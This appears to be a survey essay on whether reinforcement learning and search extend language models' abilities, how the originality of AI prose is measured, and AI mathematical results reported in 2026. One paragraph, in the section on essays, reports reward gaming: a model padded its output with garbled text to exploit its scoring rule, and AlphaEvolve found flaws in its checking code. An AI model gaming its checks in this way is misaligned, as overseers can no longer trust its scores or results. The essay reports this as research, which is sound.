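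Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning with a checker makes a model more reliable without teaching it new ways to reason. If they are right, formulaic text is less of a worry, because the pretrained model could already produce good solutions, though it seldom did, and a simple reward made them common. But this training would then be limited to what the model had learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning did widen the range of problems a model could solve, so it may be easier to teach a model new methods by example than by reward.

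### Longer training and larger models

An early objection was that the training runs had been too short. ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, trained a small reasoning model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks. It reported that the trained model solved problems the starting model could not.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared a later version, ProRL v2, and 19 other trained models with the models they started from, all of which already reasoned at length. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Yang subtracted from the third part the cases where only the starting model succeeded.

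Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. At the token limit used in training, ProRL v2's entire gain on physics came from finishing its answers within the limit. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just five held up after more sampling or a close reading.

ProRL v2's gain in new problems rises to 6.7 points if problems where the starting model ran out of tokens count as unsolved. Eight attempts is also a small sample. The starting models had already learned to reason, so the comparison would not show any new ability that came with that earlier learning.

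In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) started with a trillion-parameter base model and used no worked examples. The share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose at first, then levelled off while its single-attempt score kept climbing. They call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening", and the second matches what Yue and colleagues saw. The larger model did much better, scoring 89% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, compared with 72% after 5,200 steps for a model about a tenth of its size.

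The large model's reasoning included remarks like "brain fart" and "wing it", which Tang and colleagues suspect it picked up from internet forums. If so, the model learned from people thinking aloud online during pretraining, and the reward brought this habit out. Tang and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model a concept or proof technique that is missing from its pretraining data, but they did not test this.

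Total scores can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that trained models lost more solvable problems than they gained. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model with a 1 in 300 chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts 43% of the time.

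Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a solution. No solution is therefore strictly absent from the base model, and it matters more whether training can make a one-in-a-trillion solution likely. A reward can't do this directly, because in practice the model never produces such a solution during training.

Outside help is one way around this. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 such problems, then resumed reinforcement learning. On average, their five models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems in 256 attempts than the originals, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that score by 0.5 points. The teacher probably supplied the new ideas, and the reward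 trained the models to keep using them.

### Old skills in new combinations

A model might also reach a very unlikely solution by learning its parts separately. In 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to chain operations it already knows. Their test used functions that transform strings of letters. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) repeated the test with the same 24 functions and also found that reinforcement learning substantially improved chaining.

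Later experiments suggest that the model has to practise at least some chaining of operations. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained one copy of a model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another copy on sequences of operations. The first copy improved at single operations but little at sequences, while the second improved at both. One reason is that errors build up. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes all ten steps of a ten-step sequence about 35% of the time.

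A model that has practised short chains can often manage longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), four models got 40% to 70% of three-part problems right after training on ordinary problems, and 69% to 80% when their training included two-part problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained on Countdown also solved larger games, and games whose solutions had a structure not seen in training.

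When the model almost never chains operations successfully, reinforcement learning alone achieves little. On problems in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) that applied four string functions in a row, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A model that first learned from examples of chained functions started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, its accuracy rose from 48% to 61%.

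### New strategies

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested whether a model would invent a method it had not learned. The problems were arithmetic in a made-up number system with relabelled digits, so the model could not rely on school mathematics. In half of them, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In the other half, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The model first learned from worked examples that were solved forwards, backwards, or in a random mix of the two, then practised longer problems with a reward for correct answers.

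| Methods in the examples | Accuracy before practice | Accuracy after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model trained on both methods quickly learned which one suited which problem. The model trained on only the forward method still found the starting number just 11% of the time. The researchers never saw a new method appear. Their model was small, but the result is a good argument for keeping unusual methods in the training text, because the reward could only reinforce methods the model had already learned.

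*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is another test, based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. Exploration means harder problems of a familiar type, combination means problems that need two separately learned skills, and transformation means problems where the familiar method becomes impractical. In one example of transformation, a model learns to count the words it can spell from a few letters by listing cases. Then it has to count the words of length n that use three letters, each available n − 1 times. Listing cases takes too long when n is large, but the model can instead take the 3ⁿ words possible with unlimited letters and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

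Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems at a time. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles, but the gains in geometry were much smaller. On problems that required combining skills, accuracy mostly rose by 6 points or less. On problems that needed a new method, it stayed close to zero in most cases. In one case where accuracy started at 70%, it fell by 30 points after training on the familiar method.

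This result is limited because all the training problems rewarded the old method, so training did not favor finding a new one. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) took the opposite approach, training models directly on families of programming problems that they could not solve in many attempts. The models earned almost no reward for a long time, then their accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can take a model past what its starting version could do in practice. Such training is easier in programming than in mathematics because a program that passes three of ten tests can earn partial credit before any program passes them all.

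### Search with a scoring program

Search systems also rely on partial credit to work. In 2023, Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which paired a language model with a program that scored its output. The user supplied the scoring program and a simple starting function. The system repeatedly showed the model a couple of the best functions so far and had it write a new version, which the system ran, scored, and kept if it was good. The model did not change during the search.

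FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets, which are collections of points, on a grid with three positions in each direction, in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses stronger models than FunSearch and can rewrite whole programs. It needs thousands of model outputs, while FunSearch needed around a million. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. Later in 2025, Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve had set a record for packing circles into a square after about 150 attempts.

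The new ideas in these systems come from the model and the selection together. Suppose an improvement needs three changes, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. It would make all three at once about one time in a billion. But if the score goes up after each correct change, the system can keep that change and build on it, so it needs only about 3,000 attempts in total. Selection therefore lets the system reach programs that the model would almost never write in one attempt.

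Selection still needs good proposals, since random edits to a program nearly always break it. The 1 in 1,000 chance comes from what the model learned about code in pretraining. AlphaEvolve did worse when Google DeepMind removed the step that builds on earlier programs or used a weaker model.

The method fails when the score gives no credit for partial progress. If a program scores nothing until all three changes are in place, the system's chance of success is again one in a billion.

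### Learning without human examples

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from playing against itself. It estimated that a human player would have chosen move 37 about once in 10,000 times. It still played the move because its search and the evaluation of positions it had learned from self-play favoured it.

DeepMind then removed the human games from the training data. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started with random moves and the rules of Go. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A similar network trained on games between human experts predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. AlphaZero soon learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in the same way and beat the strongest programs in both games.

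AlphaZero learned without human games, so human data could not limit how well it played. But it had two advantages that language models mostly lack. The rules of the game determine who won, so its checker was perfect. It also played against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong and there was nearly always a winner to learn from, even when both sides played terribly. A language model that started with random tokens would never write a proof, so all its attempts would fail and it would learn nothing.

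Yue and colleagues also point out that there are at most 361 possible moves at any point in a game of Go, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Pretraining on human text makes so many choices manageable because it leads the model to write things that have some chance of being right. It also keeps the attempts close to what people write, which may be why reinforcement learning so often strengthens methods the model already has.

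### Essays, philosophy and fiction

No rules settle whether an essay is good, so developers have to use human raters or another model as the judge. Even if raters didn't prefer the familiar, a judge that is only right most of the time is a poor checker for a large search. If it wrongly passed one dull essay in 100, it would cause the same problem as the faulty checker in the earlier calculation.

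Models also tend to learn to exploit gaps in a scoring rule. In an early version of their training, Tang and colleagues did not require the model's output to stop after the answer, and the model learned to add endless garbled text. Terence Tao, a mathematician who used AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems with colleagues in 2025, wrote that it was extremely good at finding flaws in their checking code. Researchers can notice and fix such flaws in mathematics, but a flaw in a judge of essays, such as a tendency to favor confident endings, is much harder to notice because there are no correct scores to compare the judge's scores with.

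Some qualities of writing are easy to check. A program can test whether a sonnet scans and rhymes, and a model can look for contradictions in a story or for invented quotations. Philosophers can sometimes put an argument into formal logic so that a proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows. But most bad sonnets also scan, and a proof checker doesn't test whether the premises are true, which is what most disputes in philosophy are about.

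Partial credit is also hard to give for writing. Half of a good proof may contain a useful lemma, but an odd opening chapter may look like a mistake until the ending explains it. Holyoak needed three and a half months to find out which of his ideas for "The Sifter" belonged in the poem. A checker for stories would also need to compare each story with existing literature, or it would reward an exact copy of a famous one.

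Even in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, as it did for many of the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, but not that the theorem is interesting. Cantor's proofs about infinite collections were correct, yet Leopold Kronecker, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, rejected the whole subject. Training a model with Kronecker's opinion as the reward would have steered it away from the subject.

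## How original generated prose is

Researchers have no checker for prose, so they estimate its originality by searching a model's training data for the wording or ideas in its output, or by asking readers to compare the output with human writing. Creativity requires both novelty and value. A search measures only novelty, and readers usually judge quality without knowing what was in the training data, so neither method alone is enough to show that a text is creative.

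### Searching the training data

A search requires the training data, which most companies keep secret, so most of these studies use open models that are small by 2026 standards.

The researchers first index the training collection so that a program can quickly check whether a string of words occurs in it. For each word in the generated text, the program then finds the longest string ending at that word that also occurs in the collection. Researchers call a run of n consecutive words or tokens an n-gram, so "the warm stove" is a 3-gram.

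Suppose the whole collection consisted of two sentences, "The cat slept on the warm stove" and "She left the keys on the kitchen table", and a model wrote "The cat left the keys on the warm stove". The longest matches would be:

| Word | The | cat | left | the | keys | on | the | warm | stove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest match ending here | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

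At "left" the match drops to a single word because the collection never has "cat left". An n-gram is new if the longest match at its last word is shorter than n, so these lengths are enough to work out the novelty at every size:

| Size of n-gram | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New n-grams | 0 of 9 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

The share of word sequences that are new rises from zero for single words to 100% for 6-grams (sequences of six words). Nearly any text would show the same rise, so the figures are useful only when compared with those for human text.

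In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed the Pile, the 334 billion tokens used to train the Pythia models. They split the index into 30 parts of 327 gigabytes each, about 10 terabytes in total. With this kind of index, looking up a text takes no longer in a large collection than in a small one.

### Two studies with opposite results

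An earlier study, *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023), used a method called RAVEN to test three small models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. The researchers gave each model 1,000 openings from documents it had not seen and compared its continuations with what the human writers had written next.

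In short strings, the models were less original than people. For the Wikipedia models, 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text, and 17% to 22% of three-word strings were new, compared with 31%. Among strings longer than six words, the models' were new slightly more often than the human ones.

Whole sentences were often new too. One model gave 83% of its sentences a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. GPT-2 coined words such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". Its new text was usually grammatical but fairly often contradicted itself. GPT-2 also occasionally copied a training passage of more than 1,000 words. The researchers concluded that the models did not copy much, but that nobody should assume a particular passage is new without checking.

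Merrill and colleagues found the reverse with the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters:

| Size of n-gram | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 93% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% |

Pythia's short strings were new more often than people's, but its strings of more than four tokens were new less often. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger scale of their models and data might explain the difference, but two choices in the method probably explain most of it.

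One difference between the two studies is how they sampled text. For its main results, RAVEN let models choose only among the 40 most likely next words, which removes unusual word pairs. When RAVEN sampled from the full set of probabilities, as Merrill and colleagues did, the models' short strings were also new more often than the human ones.

The results also depend on which human text the model is compared with. Merrill and colleagues first used documents held back from the Pile, and Pythia's text looked more original than those at every string length. But 25% of the held-back documents shared a string of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% were exact copies, which made the human text look unoriginal. When the researchers switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete, Pythia was less original than the human text on long strings. RAVEN's human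 text also came from held-back parts of the models' own training collections, so it may have had the same problem.

*Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (October 2026) reports that 1.4% of the 13-grams in text generated by the smallest version of GPT-2 also appeared in a sample of the training collection. The share was 0.5% to 1.0% for a new type of small model and 2.7% for human text held back from the same collection. Quotations and boilerplate count as overlap and are common on human web pages, so the models' lower overlap may not mean that their prose is more original.

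The Pythia study is therefore the better guide to long strings. Its gap of five percentage points at ten tokens is real but modest, and many of the copied strings were licence notices and standard lines of code. One string of 64 tokens, the opening of a software licence that programmers also copy word for word, occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

The amount of copying varied with model size and sampling. The average longest match was 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model and 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for human text. Lower temperatures make a model favor its most likely words, which leads it to repeat more strings from its training data. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of the largest model's 10-grams were new.

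Models also copy from text in the prompt, which a search of the training data would miss. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), models received a person's product reviews and had to write new ones in the same style. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews contained between 690 and 743 sentences that exactly matched the person's own. The human comparison set, which contained the same people's reviews of different products, had 58. One near match turned "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into a sentence about "the developers". A model can score high on imitation by reusing sentences in this way.

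### Hemingway against ChatGPT

Merrill and colleagues compared Pythia with Reddit users and scientists. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025) compared language models with professionals in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, using a score they designed called the Creativity Index. It estimates how much of a text someone could piece together from snippets already on the web.

For a given length L, the program marks every word that belongs to a matching string of at least L words, then calculates the share left unmarked. In the invented sentence, the only match of five or more words is "left the keys on the". It covers five of the nine words and leaves 4/9, or 44%, unmarked. If matches of four words also count, "on the warm stove" covers two more and leaves 2/9, or 22%. The index adds up these shares over a range of lengths, so a text scores low if long stretches of it appear elsewhere.

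Lu and colleagues gave models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 the first sentence of a novel, poem or speech and had them continue it. They then searched 900 million web documents for matches to the models' text and to human writing from published books, popular modern poems and famous speeches, after removing documents that copied or quoted the human texts. Texts with fewer matches scored higher for originality. The professional writers scored 66.2% higher than the models on average, and famous novelists such as Hemingway and Dickens scored highest. Post-training on raters' preferences lowered a model's score by 30.1% on average, with a larger drop for exact matches than for paraphrases. This fits the narrowing of style that other researchers have measured after post-training.

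One of their examples is an abstract that ChatGPT wrote for a literary scholar's essay on AI and poetry. Its phrases also appear in web pages about mobile phones, recruitment software and family migration. ChatGPT almost certainly didn't copy them from those particular pages, because thousands of people write that way. The index is best understood as a measure of stock wording. The human writers in the comparison were published and often celebrated, so the 66.2% does not describe the gap between a model and an ordinary person.

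### Unseen wording and creative wording

All these scores count a phrase as original if nobody has written it before, whether or not it is any good. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such scores agree with professional writers' judgement.

Researchers took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker*. Two open models, OLMo with 7 billion parameters and OLMo-2 with 32 billion, each wrote passages based on summaries of 25 of them. Then 26 professional writers read the human and machine passages closely and rated selected phrases on whether they made sense alone, whether they made sense in context, and whether they were unusual or surprising. A phrase counted as creative if it met all three criteria. Together with a smaller test of newer models, this produced 8,618 ratings. The researchers also scored each phrase by how unlikely its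 wording was, given the models' training data.

About 91% of the phrases in the top quarter for unlikely wording were not creative by this standard. The writers called a phrase novel in only about 7% of all their ratings, so nearly any way of picking phrases would fail most of the time. Picking phrases by unlikely wording would still do better than chance, since each increase of one standard deviation in the score roughly doubled the odds that a writer would find the phrase creative.

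The score also misses good phrases. About a quarter of the creative phrases had less unusual wording than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a story about a failing couple. Every word in it is common, but the writer who marked it liked how it showed the narrator's emotional distance.

Unusual wording was less likely than ordinary wording to fit its context in the OLMo models' passages, but not in the human passages. The effect was stronger in the larger and newer OLMo model. Small models seem to produce new wording partly by making mistakes. The same trend appeared in GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, but those models wrote only five passages each, too few to establish it. A writer marked one of GPT-5's phrases, "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", as not fitting its passage.

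GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 also produced fewer creative phrases than the *New Yorker* authors. The odds that a writer would judge a phrase from either model creative were about half the odds for a human phrase. The two OLMo models had similar results despite their very different ability, though the confidence intervals for the newer pair's odds ratios run from about 0.3 to 0.94. The *New Yorker* rejects nearly all submissions, so half its rate of creative phrases may be more than most human writers manage.

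### Adding quality and comparing meaning

A better score would penalize nonsense. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combined originality O, the share of n-grams that are absent from the model's training data, with a quality rating Q between 0 and 1 from GPT-4o:

combined score = 2 × O × Q / (O + Q).

The score is the harmonic mean of Q and O, so it is low if either is low. A fluent text with Q = 0.9 and O = 0.1 scores 0.18, while a text with 0.5 for both scores 0.5. GPT-4o's ratings correlated moderately with human ratings, at 0.53 to 0.62.

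The researchers gave OLMo and Pythia models 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a simple story, writing a requested line of verse, and solving a practical problem with odd objects. On average, the base models scored below the reference answers. OLMo-7B scored 8% lower on stories, 30% on verse and 39% on practical problems, mostly because of lower quality. Raising the temperature helped up to a point, beyond which quality fell faster than originality rose.

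Post-training changed the result for verse:

| Writer of the verse | Quality | New 5-grams |
|---|---|---|
| People (reference lines) | 0.63 | 36% |
| OLMo-7B, base model | 0.39 | 41% |
| OLMo-7B after post-training | 0.62 | 71% |

By these figures, the post-trained model wrote about as well as the people and was twice as original. But more than half of the 6-grams in the human lines were already in the training data, far more than in the other two tasks. The training data probably contains some of those poems, which is the contamination that Merrill and colleagues had to remove. The story task doesn't compare OLMo with people, because its reference answers come from TinyStories, a collection that OpenAI's models wrote.

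Post-training raised originality in Padmakumar and colleagues' study but lowered it in the Creativity Index study. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest the results differ because they searched each model's own training data, whereas Lu and colleagues searched a large part of the web. Post-training could well move a model away from the exact strings in its data and toward a polished style that is common elsewhere, but Padmakumar and colleagues had only one pair of models to compare. Their later version of the study, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds newer models with up to 32 billion parameters. It reports that only some base models fall below human text from the internet, and that larger size and post-training both raise the combined score, mainly through quality.

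Searching for strings also misses paraphrase. If a model rewrites a paragraph with different words, every long string is new and the content is not. In October 2025, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched for meaning instead. They used the SmolLM and SmolLM2 models, which have up to 1.7 billion parameters and public training data. With the kind of program that Dolezal and colleagues used on web pages, they found the 100 training passages closest in meaning to each output and scored the best match. The researchers did the same for human text that was not in the training data, then divided:

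calibrated similarity = model's similarity score / typical human similarity score.

A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to its training data as new human writing would be, and a higher score means it is closer. SmolLM scored about 1 when continuing a human document, and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Without a prompt, the models wrote text that was closer to the training data than human text was, though the gap mostly narrowed as the passages grew longer. Versions trained to follow instructions were further from the data than base models. The larger SmolLM2 model was closer to its data than the smaller one, as with Pythia.

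By this measure, a small model that continues someone else's document is about as original in content as people are. But the measure can mistake errors for novelty. The researchers tried to prevent this on factual questions by counting only correct answers, yet a misleading answer passed the check in their own example. Asked what happens to swallowed gum, the base model answered that it is harmless and scored 4.88. The instruction-trained model warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51, which counted as far more novel. The reference answer is that gum passes through. The warning was accepted as correct although it describes a rare complication as if it were the usual risk.

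### Readers choosing blind

The largest shift in the evidence comes from readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, imitate 50 award-winning authors. For each author, a writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style, and a detailed outline of a real passage to recreate in up to 450 words. The writers earned $75 an excerpt and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

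The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers without such training then judged pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. For each pair, the judges chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the author's style, with the original passage beside them.

For a second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each excerpt, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o per author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded from the training data the passages that the models would have to write in the test. The table gives the odds ratios, where 1 means no preference, lower values mean readers favoured the human excerpt, and higher values mean they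 favoured the AI's.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 | 5.42 |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the same 28 expert writers chose the human excerpt over a prompted model's in 82.7% of cases. When the model was fine-tuned, they chose the AI excerpt in 62% of cases.

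Researchers checked a fine-tuned model's excerpts for word-for-word copying of the author's sentences and found none. A measure of shared word sequences stayed between 0.16 and 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical text.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn a rare style when training gives it weight. Five novels of 65,000 words each come to about 430,000 tokens. In a collection the size of FineWeb, that is one token in 35 million, so pretraining gives their style almost no weight. In fine-tuning, they are all of the training data. The median cost was $81 per author, and the gains were no larger for authors with more books, so the amount of text needed was modest.

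Some of the gain came from unlearning a chatbot's mannerisms. A leading detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained part of the link between looking like AI and losing the comparison for prompted models, but almost none of it for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning may have raised the quality scores mostly by removing these mannerisms. That could hardly account for the jump in closeness to a particular author, from 0.16 to 8.16, because plain prose without mannerisms would not resemble Ottessa Moshfegh any more than the other 49 authors in the study.

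The test doesn't show whether a model can be original, because people invented both the style and the content. The model combined them, as did the human writers it beat. Those writers were also imitating someone else for $75, which is not how they do their best work. The test used only 30 excerpts from fine-tuned models, one per author, and all the models date from 2024. Newer models might do better from a prompt alone, but the study didn't test any.

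The general readers already preferred the prompted models' writing, which trained writers disliked. When explaining their choices to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, the general readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, a character's inner life and particular images. Both groups can be right by their own criteria. But as with the poems in West and Potts's study, training a model on general readers' choices would reward easy prose. In interviews after the test, the researchers told 21 of the trained writers which texts were AI-written. Many said they could no longer trust their own taste.

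Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite a *New York Times* quiz as independent support. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. But according to the quiz's introduction, quoted in the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), the newspaper had asked the AI to choose a piece of strong writing and write its own version. The blogger, who picked the human passage in three of the five pairs, thought that some of the human samples weren't especially good and that one was so famous that readers would recognize it. A model that starts from a finished passage doesn't have to make the hardest decisions itself, so the 54% preference is some evidence about the surface of the prose but little about invention.

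### Whole stories and books

A 450-word excerpt is about one two-hundredth of a 100,000-word novel. The writers and the models also worked from an outline that gave the events in order. So the result can't show whether a model would plan a plot worth reading, keep a character consistent for 300 pages, or introduce a detail that becomes important much later. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon note that their cost figures leave out the human steering and editing that a publishable book would need.

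A model can write a story that matches nothing in its training data and then write nearly the same story for the next person. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that stories written by the same model repeat one another's plot elements, while people rarely recreate each other's plots. The same review describes a comparison of 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones. The GPT poems were formally correct but alike, and tended to use rhyme, four-line stanzas, iambic metre and the word "we".

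AI text also shows a milder form of repetition in its wording. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that collections of AI text had fewer distinct n-grams (strings of n consecutive words) for their length than comparable human collections. The difference was small for single words and grew for longer strings, so the models used a similar range of words but repeated their own phrases more. A search of the training data can't detect this repetition, because a phrase may be new to the web and still appear in every story the model writes.

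Long fiction is harder to study because models have difficulty producing it. For *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), researchers generated 8,000 four-chapter stories in English and German from the opening sentences of older novels and novellas. The stories averaged 6,500 to 9,400 words, depending on the model. The researchers had to prompt for one chapter at a time, and they dropped several models whose stories broke off, became repetitive or switched language halfway.

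AI fiction is also hard to judge. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a model rated 15 long AI-written stories almost six points higher than human readers did on a 100-point scale. Its ranking agreed moderately with the readers' overall (a correlation of 0.55) and least on style and creativity (0.38). The readers differed from one another by an average of nine points on style and creativity, so part of that disagreement is ordinary difference of taste. Many studies of AI fiction, including some that test remedies for sameness, rely on such automatic judges, and their findings on creativity are the least trustworthy. *GENIE* raises a related doubt about single scores for novelty, finding that several existing measures either picked up properties other than novelty or shifted when a story was merely reworded.

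Training on whole books is the natural next step after single-author fine-tuning. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) work at Pageshift Entertainment, a company that builds models for fiction. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, they argue that assistants write bland stories because developers train them to be honest, direct and helpful, whereas novels depend on deceit, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators.

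Their method resembles the one Chakrabarty and colleagues used, on a larger scale. They took about 6,000 public-domain novels and had other models summarize each one scene by scene, then chapter by chapter, then as a whole. They also scored each scene for qualities that a summary tends to lose, such as pace and the amount of dialogue. They then trained their model to work in the opposite direction, from a short prompt to a plan for the book, then to plans for the chapters and scenes, and finally to the author's original text. The plan roughly stands in for the unrecorded thinking behind the novel, but because it comes from the finished book, it leaves out the ideas the author tried and dropped.

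Zierstek and colleagues report that their model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations of writing quality. They were testing their own product and measuring quality, so the result doesn't show that the books are more original. Like the reader experiments, it suggests that human fiction contains more than assistants normally use, and that further training on fiction brings some of that out. The team still lists consistency over the length of a book as an unsolved problem.

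## Scientific ideas and new mathematics

Readers may never agree on which of two stories is better, but a computer can check a proof line by line. Mathematics therefore gives firmer evidence than fiction about whether language models can go beyond what people have written. The strongest results all date from 2026:

- In May, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model.
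- In September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that one of its systems had proved that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time.
- On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.
- On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.
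- On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that researchers had long seen this problem as a warm-up for the more famous P ≠ NP.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers* (2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, so the model solved or advanced about 9% of them. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had also tried other major problems without success, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In late November, Yam News still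 listed P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture as open.

Nine percent is a high success rate on problems that specialists had failed to solve. But the published proofs are only the successes from a much larger set of attempts, so they show the model's best work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a simple formula estimates how many there are below any number x. Bernhard Riemann linked the error in this estimate to points called the zeros of the zeta function. Each relevant zero has a "real part" between 0 and 1, which Riemann thought was always exactly 1/2. If the largest real part is θ, the error is at most about x^θ, ignoring slowly growing factors. There are about 2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and the estimate could be off by up to about 10^10 if θ = 1/2, or about 3 × 10^17 if θ = 7/8.

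Until October, nobody had ruled out nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. One of the October 6 proofs did, establishing a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by November, AI had shown that none of these zeros lies more than 3/8 from the 1/2 line, so their real parts are at most 7/8.

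Number theorists have analyzed the October proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one had none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. In Boden's terms the proof is a combination, one that the people who knew those techniques best had not found.

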